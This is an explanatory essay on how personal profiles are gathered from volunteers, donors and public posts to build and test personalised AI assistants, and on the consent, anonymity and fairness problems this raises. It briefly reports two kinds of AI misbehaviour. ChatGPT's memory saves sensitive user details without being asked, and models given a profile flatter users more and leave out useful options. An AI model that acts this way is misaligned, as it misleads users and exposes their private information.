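# Volunteers' Profiles in the Making of Personalised AI Assistants: Consent, Anonymity and Fairness

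## What does an AI assistant do with a profile of its user?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks given to it in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce a reply one word, or piece of a word, at a time. By default, everyone who types the same question gets much the same answer. Personalisation means changing the answer to fit what is known about the user. It relies on a user profile, a stored description of one person that may cover work, income, health, family and habits.

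Developers need profiles of real people to train personalised assistants and to test whether their answers suit users. They can get these profiles from volunteers, paid or unpaid. *Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PDR-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing AI systems) built around the profiles of 25 volunteers. The paper states that the volunteers consented, that the team anonymised the data, and that the group was diverse, and it gives enough detail for outsiders to examine each claim.

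### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to invest £20,000 of savings. Without a profile, the assistant can offer only general advice, such as paying off expensive debt, keeping a few months' spending in cash and putting the rest in a cheap, broad fund. Now suppose it has a profile showing that the user is 61, plans to retire at 64, is paying a son's university fees and can't bear to see an investment fall. A good answer would set the fees aside first and keep most of the rest out of shares, because the user will need the money soon. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) gives risk tolerance and budget as examples of what a personalised financial assistant could store.

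In an example from PDR-Bench, a beginner with basic shoes and about five free hours a week wants to finish a marathon in three months without injury. One profile describes a supply-chain manager who travels for work and has neck pain, a young daughter and an Alaskan malamute. His plan includes weekend runs with the family and the dog, posture advice, and sessions in hotel gyms. The other profile describes a graduate student of clinical psychology who lives on a scholarship and part-time work. Her plan includes a running club, cheap equipment, and early-morning runs as a mindfulness exercise.

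### What a profile looks like

The simplest profile is a list of stated facts, which the user types into a form or a settings page. Liang and colleagues call this list the persona. Their form includes name, age, home town, medical history, debts and appetite for financial risk.

Past conversations make a messier profile because they are unsorted, and a preference may appear only in passing, such as in a complaint about a hotel or a question about school fees. PDR-Bench also includes this kind of material, which it calls "context", but hired annotators produced it by acting out the volunteers' personas on a phone app.

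The remaining form is inferred memory, a store of facts about the user that the assistant's software picks out of conversations and keeps for later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 users, who had obtained copies of their data and donated them. Only 4% of the entries followed a request to remember something, though the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and may have missed requests worded differently. By their count, 28% of entries held personal data as European law defines it, and 52% held psychological details, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. These shares are rough, because a language model did the labelling and matched human annotators on personal data 74% of the time. Still, 35% of participants had health information in memory, although according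 to OpenAI's documentation ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unprompted.

Inference has since become more central to the product. According to IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, relied on explicit requests. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, "Dreaming", that goes through the chat history without being asked, and in June 2026 it based the whole memory system on a new version of that process. The new version also revises old memories as time passes, Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. OpenAI planned to extend it to free accounts within weeks. The donated histories predate this change.

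### How a profile reaches the model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, written p(w_t | w_<t). Kirk and colleagues describe personalisation as adding the user, U_i, as another condition, which gives p(w_t | w_<t, U_i). The practical methods differ in where they add U_i.

The easiest place to put a profile is the prompt, the text that goes into the model before it replies. Software pastes the profile in beside the question. This doesn't change the model, so the effect disappears without the pasted text. *PRIME* (2025) points out that the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits this method. Windows have grown a lot, but long prompts still cost money. In PDR-Bench, one search-equipped model, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, cost 2 cents per question with no profile, 3 cents with the persona and 78 cents with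 the context. To shorten the prompt, developers can first have a language model condense a long history into a brief profile, one of the methods in *When Personalization Misleads* (2026).

Retrieval keeps the profile in a store outside the model and fetches only what seems relevant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a typical version for *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. A router first checks whether the question calls for memory. If it does, the software turns the question and every stored conversation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the three conversations closest to the question, and puts them into the prompt. If the search returns the wrong conversations, the model gets irrelevant details about the user.

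Developers can also train the model on the profile, adjusting its weights (its internal numbers) so that its behaviour shifts towards the user's habits. Some fit a small add-on set of weights for each person. Others build a reward model, a second system that scores draft answers by the user's tastes, and use the scores to guide training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the drawbacks: training needs a lot of data about each user, which is often scarce; the model can fit one person's quirks too closely; and training costs far more than prompting or retrieval.

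### Training, testing and serving

A volunteer should ask what the profile is for, because the same page of facts carries different risks in different uses.

Training a model on personal details creates a risk that it will later reveal them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, warns in *Personalised AI* of model inversion attacks, in which someone uses a model's outputs to recover its training data. It thinks personalised models may be more exposed to these attacks because they process more personal information, including intimate matters such as finances.

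Testing exposes a volunteer's profile by copying it, and the volunteer gets no better advice in return. In PDR-Bench's main comparison, the persona goes to ten systems, several of them commercial services, and then to a judge model, a language model that scores the other systems' answers. Benchmark developers also publish their material so that others can repeat the test, and anyone can then download it.

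A live user's profile serves the person it describes, who hopes to get better advice from it. But the profile is tied to an account, it grows with use, and a mistake in it affects that person's own answers. Requests from live use can also be turned into tests. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark for research assistants, draws its tasks from de-identified requests that people had made to Perplexity's research service.

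### How much a profile adds

PDR-Bench tests deep research agents, assistants that search the web and write long reports. It pairs 50 tasks with 25 profiles to make 250 questions, of which Liang and colleagues used 150 in their main experiments to save computing costs. Each system answered with the task alone, the task plus context, and the task plus the stated persona.

The personalisation score works as follows. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5, takes the task and the persona and divides a total weight of 1 among four dimensions: fit with the user's goals, fit of content, fit of presentation, and practical usefulness. Under each dimension it writes detailed criteria, again with weights that add up to 1. The report then gets a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and the score is the weighted average:

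P = Σ_d w_d Σ_c w_c s_c

where w_d is the weight of a dimension, w_c the weight of a criterion within it, and s_c the mark.

| System | Task only | With context | With stated persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 4.57 | 4.70 | 5.12 |
| O3 Deep Research | 5.13 | 5.48 | 5.46 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 3.58 | 4.19 | 4.58 |
| OAgents | 6.17 | 6.53 | 6.78 |
| DeerFlow | 5.11 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
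| MiroFlow | 5.82 | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 3.96 | 4.55 | 4.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.37 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.52 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.79 | 4.41 | 4.52 |

All ten systems scored higher with the persona than with no profile, by 0.62 points on average. Context helped less consistently, and DeerFlow and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with it than with no user information. O3 did no better with the persona than with context. Liang and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that scores rise with more user information across all systems.

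There are reasons to read the gains cautiously. The judge derives its criteria from the persona, and in the persona condition the assistant has that same text in its prompt, so a report that repeats the user's details back is well placed to score. The score also seems to pick up general quality. OAgents with no information about the user outscored eight of the other nine systems with the full persona, and it's hard to see how that could be personalisation. (OAgents and PDR-Bench have several authors in common.)

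A further experiment tested whether memory systems could make context as useful as a persona. On 50 questions, Perplexity Deep Research scored 3.69 without a memory system, 3.55 with Mem0, 3.88 with Memory OS and 4.26 with O-Mem, which shares authors with the benchmark. The persona score given for comparison, 4.58, is identical to the score for the full 150 questions, so it may not be directly comparable with the 50-question scores.

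To check GPT-5's judging, Liang and colleagues had people mark reports by two systems on 15 questions, using the same criteria. GPT-5 and the human markers agreed on which report was better on a given criterion in only 43% of comparisons. That is low, though less bad than it would be if there were only two possible outcomes. The formula also counts ties, so GPT-5 was counted as wrong if it scored two reports slightly differently when the humans scored them equally. Its individual marks were off by 1.40 points on average, more than twice the average gain from a persona. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over 150 questions, but a consistent bias towards reports that mention personal details about the user would not.

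Evidence from real users gives more reason to doubt PDR-Bench's scores. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had 21 researchers use a personalised research assistant and rate its work. The users were satisfied with 73% of what they got, but they found nine kinds of flaw that judge models had missed, including profiles that overstated their expertise. None of the judge models tested predicted the users' ratings better than always guessing the most common rating. A stated persona probably does improve an assistant's answers, but PDR-Bench's scores are weak evidence of how much a user would notice the improvement.

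### Benefits and risks

Kirk and colleagues set the benefits of personalisation beside its risks because the two often have the same cause. For the individual, a personalised assistant can be quicker and more useful, respect the user's values, give a sense of control and offer something like companionship. But a very useful assistant may also breed dependence, and one that seems to understand people may lead them to confide more than they should. The other risks to individuals are the unpaid effort of giving feedback, the reinforcement of existing biases, profiling by group, and loss of privacy. For society, they hope for better service to people whom standard models serve badly, such as speakers of neglected languages, and they fear polarisation, manipulation and unequal access. They add that profiling and intrusion are more likely when a system infers traits silently, while explicit ratings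 do more to reinforce selection bias.

When they wrote, much of this rested on analogy with social media and recommendation systems. Wang and colleagues have since measured some of it in 13 models, giving them a profile in the prompt, retrieved memories, both or neither. On questions where the user's identity is irrelevant, such as school arithmetic, they scored how well each model kept personal details out of its answers. With a profile, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100 to 12, while GPT-5.4-mini fell only to 97.3. On requests for advice, GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the options useful to the user without a profile and 34.2% with one. Models also flattered users more when they had a profile. Telling the model to consider first whether it needed the profile removed most of the irrelevant references but did little to restore the missing options. These are stress tests with partly invented profiles,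 and judge models did much of the scoring. Human checkers agreed with 84 to 90% of a sample of the judgements, but they were reviewing those judgements rather than scoring the answers themselves, which makes agreement more likely.

### Words for identity

Loss of privacy is the risk that affects volunteers most directly, and discussing it requires a few terms that data protection law defines more exactly.

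A direct identifier is a detail that identifies a person by itself, such as a telephone number. A quasi-identifier, such as a home town, can identify someone only in combination with other details. Thousands of people come from Leeds and thousands are vets, but there may be only one 61-year-old vet from Leeds with an Alaskan malamute.

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces each person's name, but someone with additional information can link the code back to the person. A profile labelled "User 7" is pseudonymised if the developer keeps a spreadsheet recording who User 7 is. Data are anonymous if nobody can link them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used; the average age of several thousand volunteers is an example. De-identification means removing or altering identifying details, whether or not the result is anonymous. Liang and colleagues call their data "strictly anonymized"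 in their ethics statement, but in the next sentence they make the weaker claim that the published profiles are "de-identified and abstracted derivatives" of the originals.

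## What do volunteers hand over, and how is it collected?

The 25 volunteers for PDR-Bench filled in a long form about themselves and chose tasks they cared about. Hired annotators made up the rest of each profile. Other teams have had volunteers talk to an assistant, join a data-sharing programme inside a product, or hand over their chat histories. Some have used public posts instead of volunteers. Later sections cover other methods, including interviews and invented profiles. The method affects how much a profile reveals, how accurate it is, and who can control it afterwards.

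### The PDR-Bench form

Liang and colleagues recruited volunteers who differed in age, profession, income and life stage, and gave them standard training on authenticity and privacy. These aims conflict because an authentic profile is true and specific, while people usually protect their privacy by being vague. The volunteers then entered their own details in a six-part form.

| Part of the form | Details |
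| --- | --- |
| Basic facts | Name, age, gender, occupation; family members and pets; permanent residence and home town |
| Behaviour | Most-used apps and time spent on them; social life online; daily routine; spending patterns; regular travel |
| Surroundings and character | Preferred times of day; frequent places and travel radius; personality; style of making decisions |
| Tastes | Food, accommodation, shopping, travel and exercise; saved articles, videos, screenshots, books, films, singers and actors |
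| Health | Medical history, mental condition, physical fitness, health needs |
| Money | Income, assets, debts and spending; investment experience and knowledge; appetite for risk |

The name is a direct identifier, and most of the other answers are quasi-identifiers. Some fields reveal more when combined. For instance, residence, frequent places and daily routine show where someone is likely to be at a given hour. The family fields also describe relatives, who did not fill in the form. Liang and colleagues note beside the form that they anonymised all private data for release, so the published profiles should contain less than the volunteers wrote.

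Each volunteer then read all 50 research tasks and picked the ones that were personally relevant. A committee adjusted the choices until every task had five volunteers, an average of ten tasks per volunteer. The choices also reveal something about the volunteers, since the tasks cover topics such as health care and financial planning. Matching tasks to volunteers in this way makes the benchmark more realistic, because a retired person, for example, is less likely to get a question about a first job.

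The volunteers do not appear to have judged the reports that the systems wrote for them. Liang and colleagues describe the people who checked the judge model's scores only as human experts.

### Six annotators and 25 digital lives

Six trained annotators acted out the volunteers' lives to create the "context" described earlier. They produced 5,939 items in 85 person-days for about $6,000. That is roughly 240 items and three and a half days of work per volunteer.

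The annotators collected at least five pieces of content to match each preference in a volunteer's persona. These could be screenshots of social media posts, links to articles and videos, purchase records, product reviews, or conversations with friends. Between 20% and 50% of the items for each person had to be conversations. The annotators also saved notes in the phone app about things like travel hopes and family plans, and talked to its built-in assistant. The app's software then processed everything into the finished context.

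The instructions allowed annotators to invent some material, as long as it was plausible and consistent with the rest of the persona. For a persona who likes basketball, an annotator could add an article about a recent Lakers game, or a chat with a friend about whether Michael Jordan or LeBron James was the better player.

The personas are volunteers' descriptions of themselves, but the digital lives are simulated. The basketball fan may never have read the article or had the argument. Liang and colleagues blur this difference when they call the combined profiles authentic and write that the simulated data captures each user's evolving interests and habits. The data reflects an annotator's idea of how such a person would behave. It can't include a habit that the volunteer forgot to mention or preferred to hide, except by chance, because the annotators had only the persona to work from.

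This also changes what the scores in the previous section mean. A system given the context has to recover a persona from clues that someone deliberately put there. Real records would probably be harder to use, though they might also contain useful facts that no form covers.

### The reversibility rule

The most critical quality standard in the annotators' instructions was "reversibility". Every item had to point clearly to a particular trait of the persona. After collecting the items, the annotators had to check whether a reader could work backwards from them to the person's profession, interests and personality. Items too generic for this counted as non-compliant.

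For the 61-year-old vet from Leeds in the previous section, a message to a colleague about the right dose of painkiller for a spaniel would pass, but a screenshot of the weather forecast would fail because almost anyone might have it.

The rule exists because a benchmark can't fairly test whether a system infers someone's preferences unless the material contains evidence of them. But the rule also produces a record with little of the trivial content that fills real people's phones.

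It also works against anonymity. A context that passes the test describes the same person a second time, across hundreds of items. If the developers delete the vet's occupation from the persona but keep the messages about spaniels, they have removed very little identifying information. The risk to a real volunteer depends on how specific the persona was when the annotators received it and what the team removed afterwards.

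### What the ethics statement promises

Liang and colleagues give assurances of informed consent, anonymisation and diversity in their ethics statement. These need to be examined separately, because any one could be true without the others. A volunteer can freely agree to something that leaves them identifiable, and 25 well-protected people can still be a narrow group. For example, all of the personas and contexts come from work in Chinese, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge as a cultural limit, although they supply an English version.

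The statement also contains the sentence "The study involves no sensitive or harmful content." That seems inconsistent with a form covering medical history, mental condition and debts. The sentence may mean that the tasks contain nothing violent or offensive. But health care is one of the benchmark's ten subject areas, and a report on health care written around someone's medical history is sensitive. Someone who read only the ethics statement would not guess that the volunteers had disclosed such information.

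### A questionnaire and set tasks

Volunteers can also produce the conversations themselves. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 native Chinese speakers through public notices and social media to build PersTurnBench, the benchmark presented in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*. All the volunteers had used AI assistants before. Registering for the study and completing the tasks counted as consent.

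Each participant first filled in a profile covering gender, age, occupation, personality, interests, and travel, dining and spending habits. Participants chose every answer except age from a list of tags or options. This limits how much anyone can disclose by accident, but it also loses detail, since "likes outdoor sport" fits both a marathon runner and someone who plays golf twice a year.

The participants then worked through up to 19 tasks with an assistant, planning recipes, presents, trips and ways to learn a skill. The researchers supplied each situation but told participants to follow their own needs and preferences. The conversations are therefore partly staged, but the tastes participants express in them should be real.

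After each conversation, the participant rated every reply from 1 to 5. For a score of 3 or less, they also chose a reason, such as too little detail or an impractical plan. The study produced 1,833 conversations and 8,060 rated replies. It paid participants about 8 to 10 yuan (a little over a dollar) per conversation, probably less than $3,000 in total. PDR-Bench spent about twice as much on simulating its volunteers.

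The ratings are especially valuable because they come from the person the assistant was meant to help. Wang and colleagues used them to test whether a judge model could predict how satisfied someone would be. On a subset of 20 people, a judge with no memory of the person gave scores that had a correlation of only 0.14 with the participants' own ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). With a memory built from the person's profile and ratings on other kinds of task, the correlation rose to 0.30. Past ratings evidently contain information that a generic judge lacks, although 0.30 is still weak agreement.

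Even this modest collection required direct identifiers, because the researchers needed names, phone numbers and bank details to pay people. They kept these apart from the research data. They also scanned the conversations for phone numbers, email addresses and similar patterns, and the matches were public or machine-generated contact details, such as those of hotels. The researchers acknowledge that the scan may have missed personal information in the free text.

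PersTurnBench's narrow scope probably protects participants more than the scan does, because recipes and presents seldom require anyone to reveal an illness or a debt. For the same reason, it can't show how well an assistant would advise someone who is ill or in debt. Its participants were also disproportionately students.

### An opt-in programme inside a product

A company with a popular assistant can draw tasks from its users' conversations instead of inventing them. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used logs from users of a mainstream Chinese assistant. These users had joined an opt-in programme and authorised the use of their conversations for research and for improving the service. Some of the paper's authors belong to the team behind Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese technology company Tencent.

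The researchers started with 71,221 conversation sessions in which a user had given explicit negative feedback, and reduced them to 1,000 test cases. These include 85 on health, 95 on personal finance and 125 on companionship and casual chat. The subjects are far more intimate than PersTurnBench's, and the users were discussing their own problems. But because every case comes from a session with negative feedback, the collection doesn't represent everyday use.

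Members did not fill in a profile for this benchmark. The researchers instead gave each person a label on seven characteristics:

- how freely they had given likes and dislikes over the past 30 days
- age band
- spending level, judged by the price tier of their device
- how heavily they used AI
- life stage, such as student, parent or retired person, inferred from conversations
- type of place where they lived, such as a large city or the countryside
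- level of schooling, also inferred from conversations

Software turns these labels into a short description, such as a well-educated working adult in a major city who owns an expensive device, uses AI often and tends to be critical. Many people fit that description, which is good for privacy. The labels may be wrong, since an expensive phone could be a gift or belong to an employer. Hong and colleagues warn that the labels may carry demographic or socioeconomic biases and that nobody should use them to make important decisions about individuals.

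In the tests, these coarse labels seem to have helped a reward model judge answers more than they helped assistants write them. The team trained the model to predict which of two replies a user would prefer, and its accuracy on real users' preferences rose from 77% to 82% when it had their labels. But when assistants received the labels before answering, the model picked their answers over ones written without the labels in only 45.2% of comparisons.

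The 1,000 cases are a small part of what members contributed. The team also used 135,915 real follow-up messages, from about 36,000 sessions, to build a simulated user for testing assistants. Before each reply, the simulator retrieves a few of these messages as examples of how people react. A member's data may therefore become a test question, training data for a reward model, or an example for the simulated user.

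For the published cases, the researchers removed account identifiers and scanned the text for twelve kinds of personal detail. A language model then rewrote every query, and ten human reviewers checked the results. The rewriting makes it harder to trace a message to its author, but it also removes the users' own wording from the published questions, which matters for a benchmark about individual users.

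### Donated chat histories

In data donation, volunteers get their own data from a company and give researchers a copy. European data protection law makes this possible by giving people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Researchers can then study a commercial assistant without relying on its maker to choose the data.

Dash and colleagues used this kind of collection for the study of ChatGPT's memory introduced earlier. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. Such an export contains the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, the time of each, the conversations the user shared and the replies the user rated.

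The exports also show where ChatGPT saved memories, because the internal tool it uses, called "bio", leaves a confirmation message. The researchers searched for these messages and traced each memory back to the user's message that had led to it. The 2,050 memories came from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the 80 participants.

ChatGPT had added 96% of the entries without a detected request, and only 25 participants had ever asked it to remember, change or forget something. About 7% of entries contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, such as religion and health, with health the most common.

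The figures are more worrying when counted by participant than by entry. Personal data appeared in 28% of entries, but 91% of participants had at least one entry containing it, and 54% had at least one containing specially protected data, such as a mention of an illness.

The psychological entries, 52% of the total, mostly recorded desires, such as a wish to make meaningful changes in life. Intentions, emotions and beliefs were less common. One published example describes a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and little immediate access to doctors. PDR-Bench's form has fields for health and finances, but a volunteer filling them in one at a time might never mention that connection.

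Dash and colleagues report that 84% of these memories are directly grounded in what users had said, but that figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. It measures the share of a memory's words that also appear in the comparison text, which includes ChatGPT's earlier memories of the same person. Many entries begin with the word "User", so they match earlier entries on that word automatically. An old mistake could also make a new one look well supported. When the researchers compared the memories only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%.

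Their other, more informative test used a judge model to check whether each memory followed from the record. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some in the last group may have come from uploaded files that were not available to the judge. Others were guesses. For example, after one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which is probably true but not something the user had said. On a sample of 50 memories, the judge's ratings matched those of human annotators about 94% of the time.

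In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed a larger and more international sample. More than 1,200 people, including some in India, Brazil and Pakistan, had donated their ChatGPT exports. Of these donors, 766 had at least one memory, and together they had 12,112. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had requested them. That figure is not directly comparable with the 4% in the smaller study, which came from a word search, but both support the conclusion that ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the memories without being asked.

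About 65% of the memories in the larger sample contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Many would fail PDR-Bench's reversibility rule, because a preference for bullet points, for example, reveals very little about a person's job or character. The simulated contexts probably make such traits seem easier to infer than they are.

The exceptions Garimella found were 84 highly sensitive memories from 46 users, including the username and password for a student's database, lists of psychiatric drugs with doses, and a record of missed mortgage payments. A careful volunteer would leave such details off a form, but a donor may not remember having typed them.

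Donors also hand over information about other people. In Garimella's sample, 703 memories from 205 users (more than a quarter of those with memories) contained identifying details about someone else, such as a child's name and age or a spouse's employer. The children, spouses and colleagues described had no say in whether this information was shared.

Entries that are harmless individually can also identify someone when combined. A language model rated 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk, but nobody tested these estimates by trying to find the people. Garimella describes the whole analysis as a first pass, done in a few hours with AI coding tools for less than $10, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. The figures for the rarer categories are especially uncertain because a few labelling mistakes could change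 them a lot.

Donation gives researchers a record of what people did before they knew anyone would study it, so they couldn't have changed their behaviour for the study. But it attracts heavy users who are willing to share. Of the 80 participants in the smaller study, 58 were men, about two-thirds were under 35, and only two were 65 or older. A donor can refuse to take part, but checking years of messages before handing them over would take days. After the donation, both the researchers and the company have the data.

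### People who never volunteered

Some benchmarks use data from people who have not agreed to take part. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) gathered public posts for *StreamProfileBench* from five Chinese platforms, including Weibo and Xiaohongshu, over 30 days in June and July 2025. The platforms carried about 137 million posts a day. The researchers narrowed these down to more than 120,000 posts from 7,451 people.

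They use the posts to test whether a language model can keep a profile up to date. The model reads a batch of someone's posts, revises its written description of the person, and predicts which topics they will post about next. They then check the predictions against the real posts, so no volunteer has to confirm anything. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52% of the correct topics, compared with 24% for random choice.

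The selection method resembles PDR-Bench's reversibility rule. A language model graded users from 1 to 5 on how clearly their posts conveyed an individual personality, and the researchers rejected those whose posts revealed too little. They also removed advertisers and automated accounts, which is reasonable. But none of the remaining people volunteered to be included, and they are unusually easy to profile.

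Wang and colleagues replaced usernames with codes and removed ten kinds of personal detail, including phone numbers, bank details and users' own names. They deliberately kept locations, schools and employers, and left the rest of the wording unchanged so that the posts would remain useful. Their licence forbids commercial profiling and attempts to identify anyone. They also promise to act on removal requests from identifiable users, but this helps only people who find out that they are in the benchmark.

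Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SocialPersona*, studied fewer people in more depth. They started with 8,000 candidate accounts, looked for ordinary users with 5 to 5,000 followers, excluded celebrities and brands, and ended up with 171 people. They collected up to 200 posts from each person over two years, with an average of 177 posts and 130 images per person.

Language models proposed a list of interests for each person, and human annotators spent about 350 hours checking the lists against the posts. The final 2,597 tags cover seven areas, including food, travel, gaming and pets, and separate lasting interests from recent ones. The tested models recovered only some of these tags. When they read a whole timeline at once, they produced an average of 1.5 tags per area where the person had interests, compared with 3.4 in the checked profiles.

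Zhang and colleagues took more care than the StreamProfileBench team over what they inferred and released. They excluded health, politics and identity from the tags, withheld the original images, and published only a de-identified part of the text with image captions. Other researchers must apply for access to the full benchmark. Anyone with full access may still be able to infer what the annotators left out, because excluding health from the tags doesn't remove it from two years of posts.

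Public posts show what people chose to write about unprompted, and researchers can collect them from thousands of people at little cost. But someone who posts holiday photographs for 200 followers has not agreed to let researchers build a profile from them. Choosing ordinary users over celebrities makes the data more representative of everyday life, though these users have less reason to expect that strangers will study them.

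### The routes compared

Donated histories come closest to the information an assistant really has about its user, but they also reveal the most about the volunteer. The other collection methods offer less realism, detail or consent.

| Route | Data obtained | Who controls it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long form plus simulated records, as in PDR-Bench | Detailed facts from 25 people and 5,939 simulated items | The research team, then anyone who downloads the published version | Very intimate answers, combined with digital lives that the volunteers did not live |
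| Questionnaire plus set tasks, as in PersTurnBench | Multiple-choice profiles, 1,833 conversations and 8,060 ratings from 115 people | The research team, then anyone who downloads the published version | Partly staged conversations on four low-risk subjects, with many student participants |
| Opt-in programme in a product, as in UXBench Pro | Real conversations and inferred labels; 1,000 published cases | Users decide whether to join; the company holds the logs and decides how to use them | Coarse labels that may be wrong, and a sample drawn from complaints |
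| Data donation, as in the studies by Dash and colleagues and Garimella | Full chat histories, including 2,050 memories from 65 people and 12,112 from 766 | Donors decide whether to share; researchers then hold a copy and the company keeps the original | Donors may share secrets they have forgotten and details about other people |
| Public posts, as in StreamProfileBench and SocialPersona | Posts from 7,451 people over 30 days, and from 171 people over two years | The researchers; the people described can object only if they find out | Nobody agreed to take part |

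## When is a volunteer's consent informed?

Consent is informed when a person agrees freely and understands what will happen and what could go wrong. The best-known statement of this idea is *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979. Congress had created the commission after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report requires researchers to give people the relevant information, make sure they understand it, and leave them free to refuse. People must also know that they can withdraw at any time, and later codes of research ethics often treat this as a fourth condition.

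### The four conditions applied to a profile

Disclosure means telling volunteers whatever would matter to their decision. "We will use your answers for AI research" is too vague, because someone deciding whether to mention neck pain needs to know which companies' systems will receive the answer and whether it will appear in a file anyone can download. Liang and colleagues say they told the PDR-Bench volunteers about the purpose of the research, the use of the data, the anonymisation procedures and the form of the public release. Those are the right subjects, but the paper doesn't reproduce the consent form, so readers can't tell how specific the explanation was.

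Volunteers also need to know what software might infer about them. Balepur and colleagues tested their research assistant on profiles that a language model had inferred from computer scientists' published papers. One inference was that an author's "slightly awkward phrasing" suggested a non-native English background. The team reports no similar inference from its interviews with real users, who could see the evidence for each inference and edit or disable it. Giving users this control is a sensible safeguard, because they can't consent in advance to inferences they can't foresee.

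A volunteer's understanding is hard to establish, because people can sign a consent form without understanding it. *The Belmont Report* suggests testing comprehension in some cases. Volunteers are most likely to miss a profile's indirect risks, for example that their job, town and dog can together identify them.

A choice is free if people can refuse without losing something they need. They should also be able to skip individual questions, so that a person can describe their hobbies and leave the debts section blank. Liang and colleagues don't say whether their volunteers could skip questions.

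They do say that volunteers could withdraw at any time without consequence. The next section examines what withdrawal can achieve once other people have copies.

### How much do participants understand?

In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg surveyed 157 people in the United States, most of whom had used ChatGPT. Respondents averaged 6.7 out of 8 on a true-or-false quiz about AI but knew much less about what happens to their conversations. Asked how language models use what people type, 48% said it trains future models and 22% said they didn't know. Each person apparently gave only one answer, since the published percentages add up to 100%, so some who chose another answer may also have known about training. Still, 48% described themselves as unfamiliar with the models' data privacy policies,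 and only 9% as very familiar.

In the main part of the study, each participant read 12 short descriptions of imaginary studies involving conversations with a language model, and said whether they would take part in each. The descriptions varied in seven ways, including the topic, how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would use it for training.

Anonymity had by far the largest effect. People were willing to join about 80% of the studies that promised full anonymity, 60% of those that warned of some remaining risk, and 40% of those that linked conversations to names and email addresses. But Alzughbi and colleagues also say that full anonymity is extremely hard to guarantee for free conversation, because people reveal themselves indirectly. Researchers therefore often can't keep the promise that most attracts volunteers. For example, after Anthropic published interviews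 with consenting professionals, an outside researcher identified some of them.

People were slightly more willing to take part if a model would be trained on their data to tailor its answers to them than if there was no training. But the descriptions they were given mentioned the benefits of training and left out the risk that a model might later reveal what it had learned, so the result shows how people respond to an incomplete explanation. Alzughbi and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that researchers shouldn't treat participants' indifference as permission to weaken protections.

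Their conclusion that participants decided deliberately is less convincing. Their evidence is that ratings of comfort, safety, usefulness and trust statistically accounted for the effect of a study's features on willingness to join. This shows that people's decisions matched their feelings about a study, but not that they understood the risks.

Real consent forms are longer than these descriptions, and people often don't read long documents. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Volunteers for a study may read more carefully than people signing up to a website, but giving them a long form doesn't guarantee that they will understand it.

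Talking to people seems to improve their understanding more than rewriting the consent form does. Flory and Emanuel (2004), in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research*, reviewed 42 trials, mostly in medicine. Videos and improved forms had limited success, while longer one-to-one conversations looked the most promising. A team with only 25 volunteers could have such a conversation with each of them.

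### Five permissions in one signature

A single signature often covers five separate permissions:

- collection: the team may record and store the profile
- testing: the team may send it to assistants and judge models
- training: developers may use it to adjust a model
- publication: the team may release it, in full or edited
- reuse: strangers may use it for purposes of their own

A volunteer could reasonably grant some of these and refuse others. Someone might be glad to have ten assistants plan their marathon training but not want their debts on a public website.

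Reuse is the hardest thing for volunteers to picture in advance, and PDR-Bench provides a real case. Other researchers took the volunteers' persona files from the benchmark's public repository for *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), a study of how research agents use information about a person. A language model chose one fact from a persona, wrote a message in the volunteer's voice, then wrote a second version that differed only in that fact.

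One message describes a computer science undergraduate who lives in Suzhou on scholarships and parental support, and likes cheap but clean hotels. It ends "Also, I am male" in one version and "Also, I am female" in the other. The researchers attached each version to the same request for a backpacking itinerary and compared the agent's work. The paper prints much of this message in translation, along with statements based on other personas. One mentions a rented studio flat in central Hangzhou, close to the person's employer, and another mentions a family's willingness to spend on their child's education.

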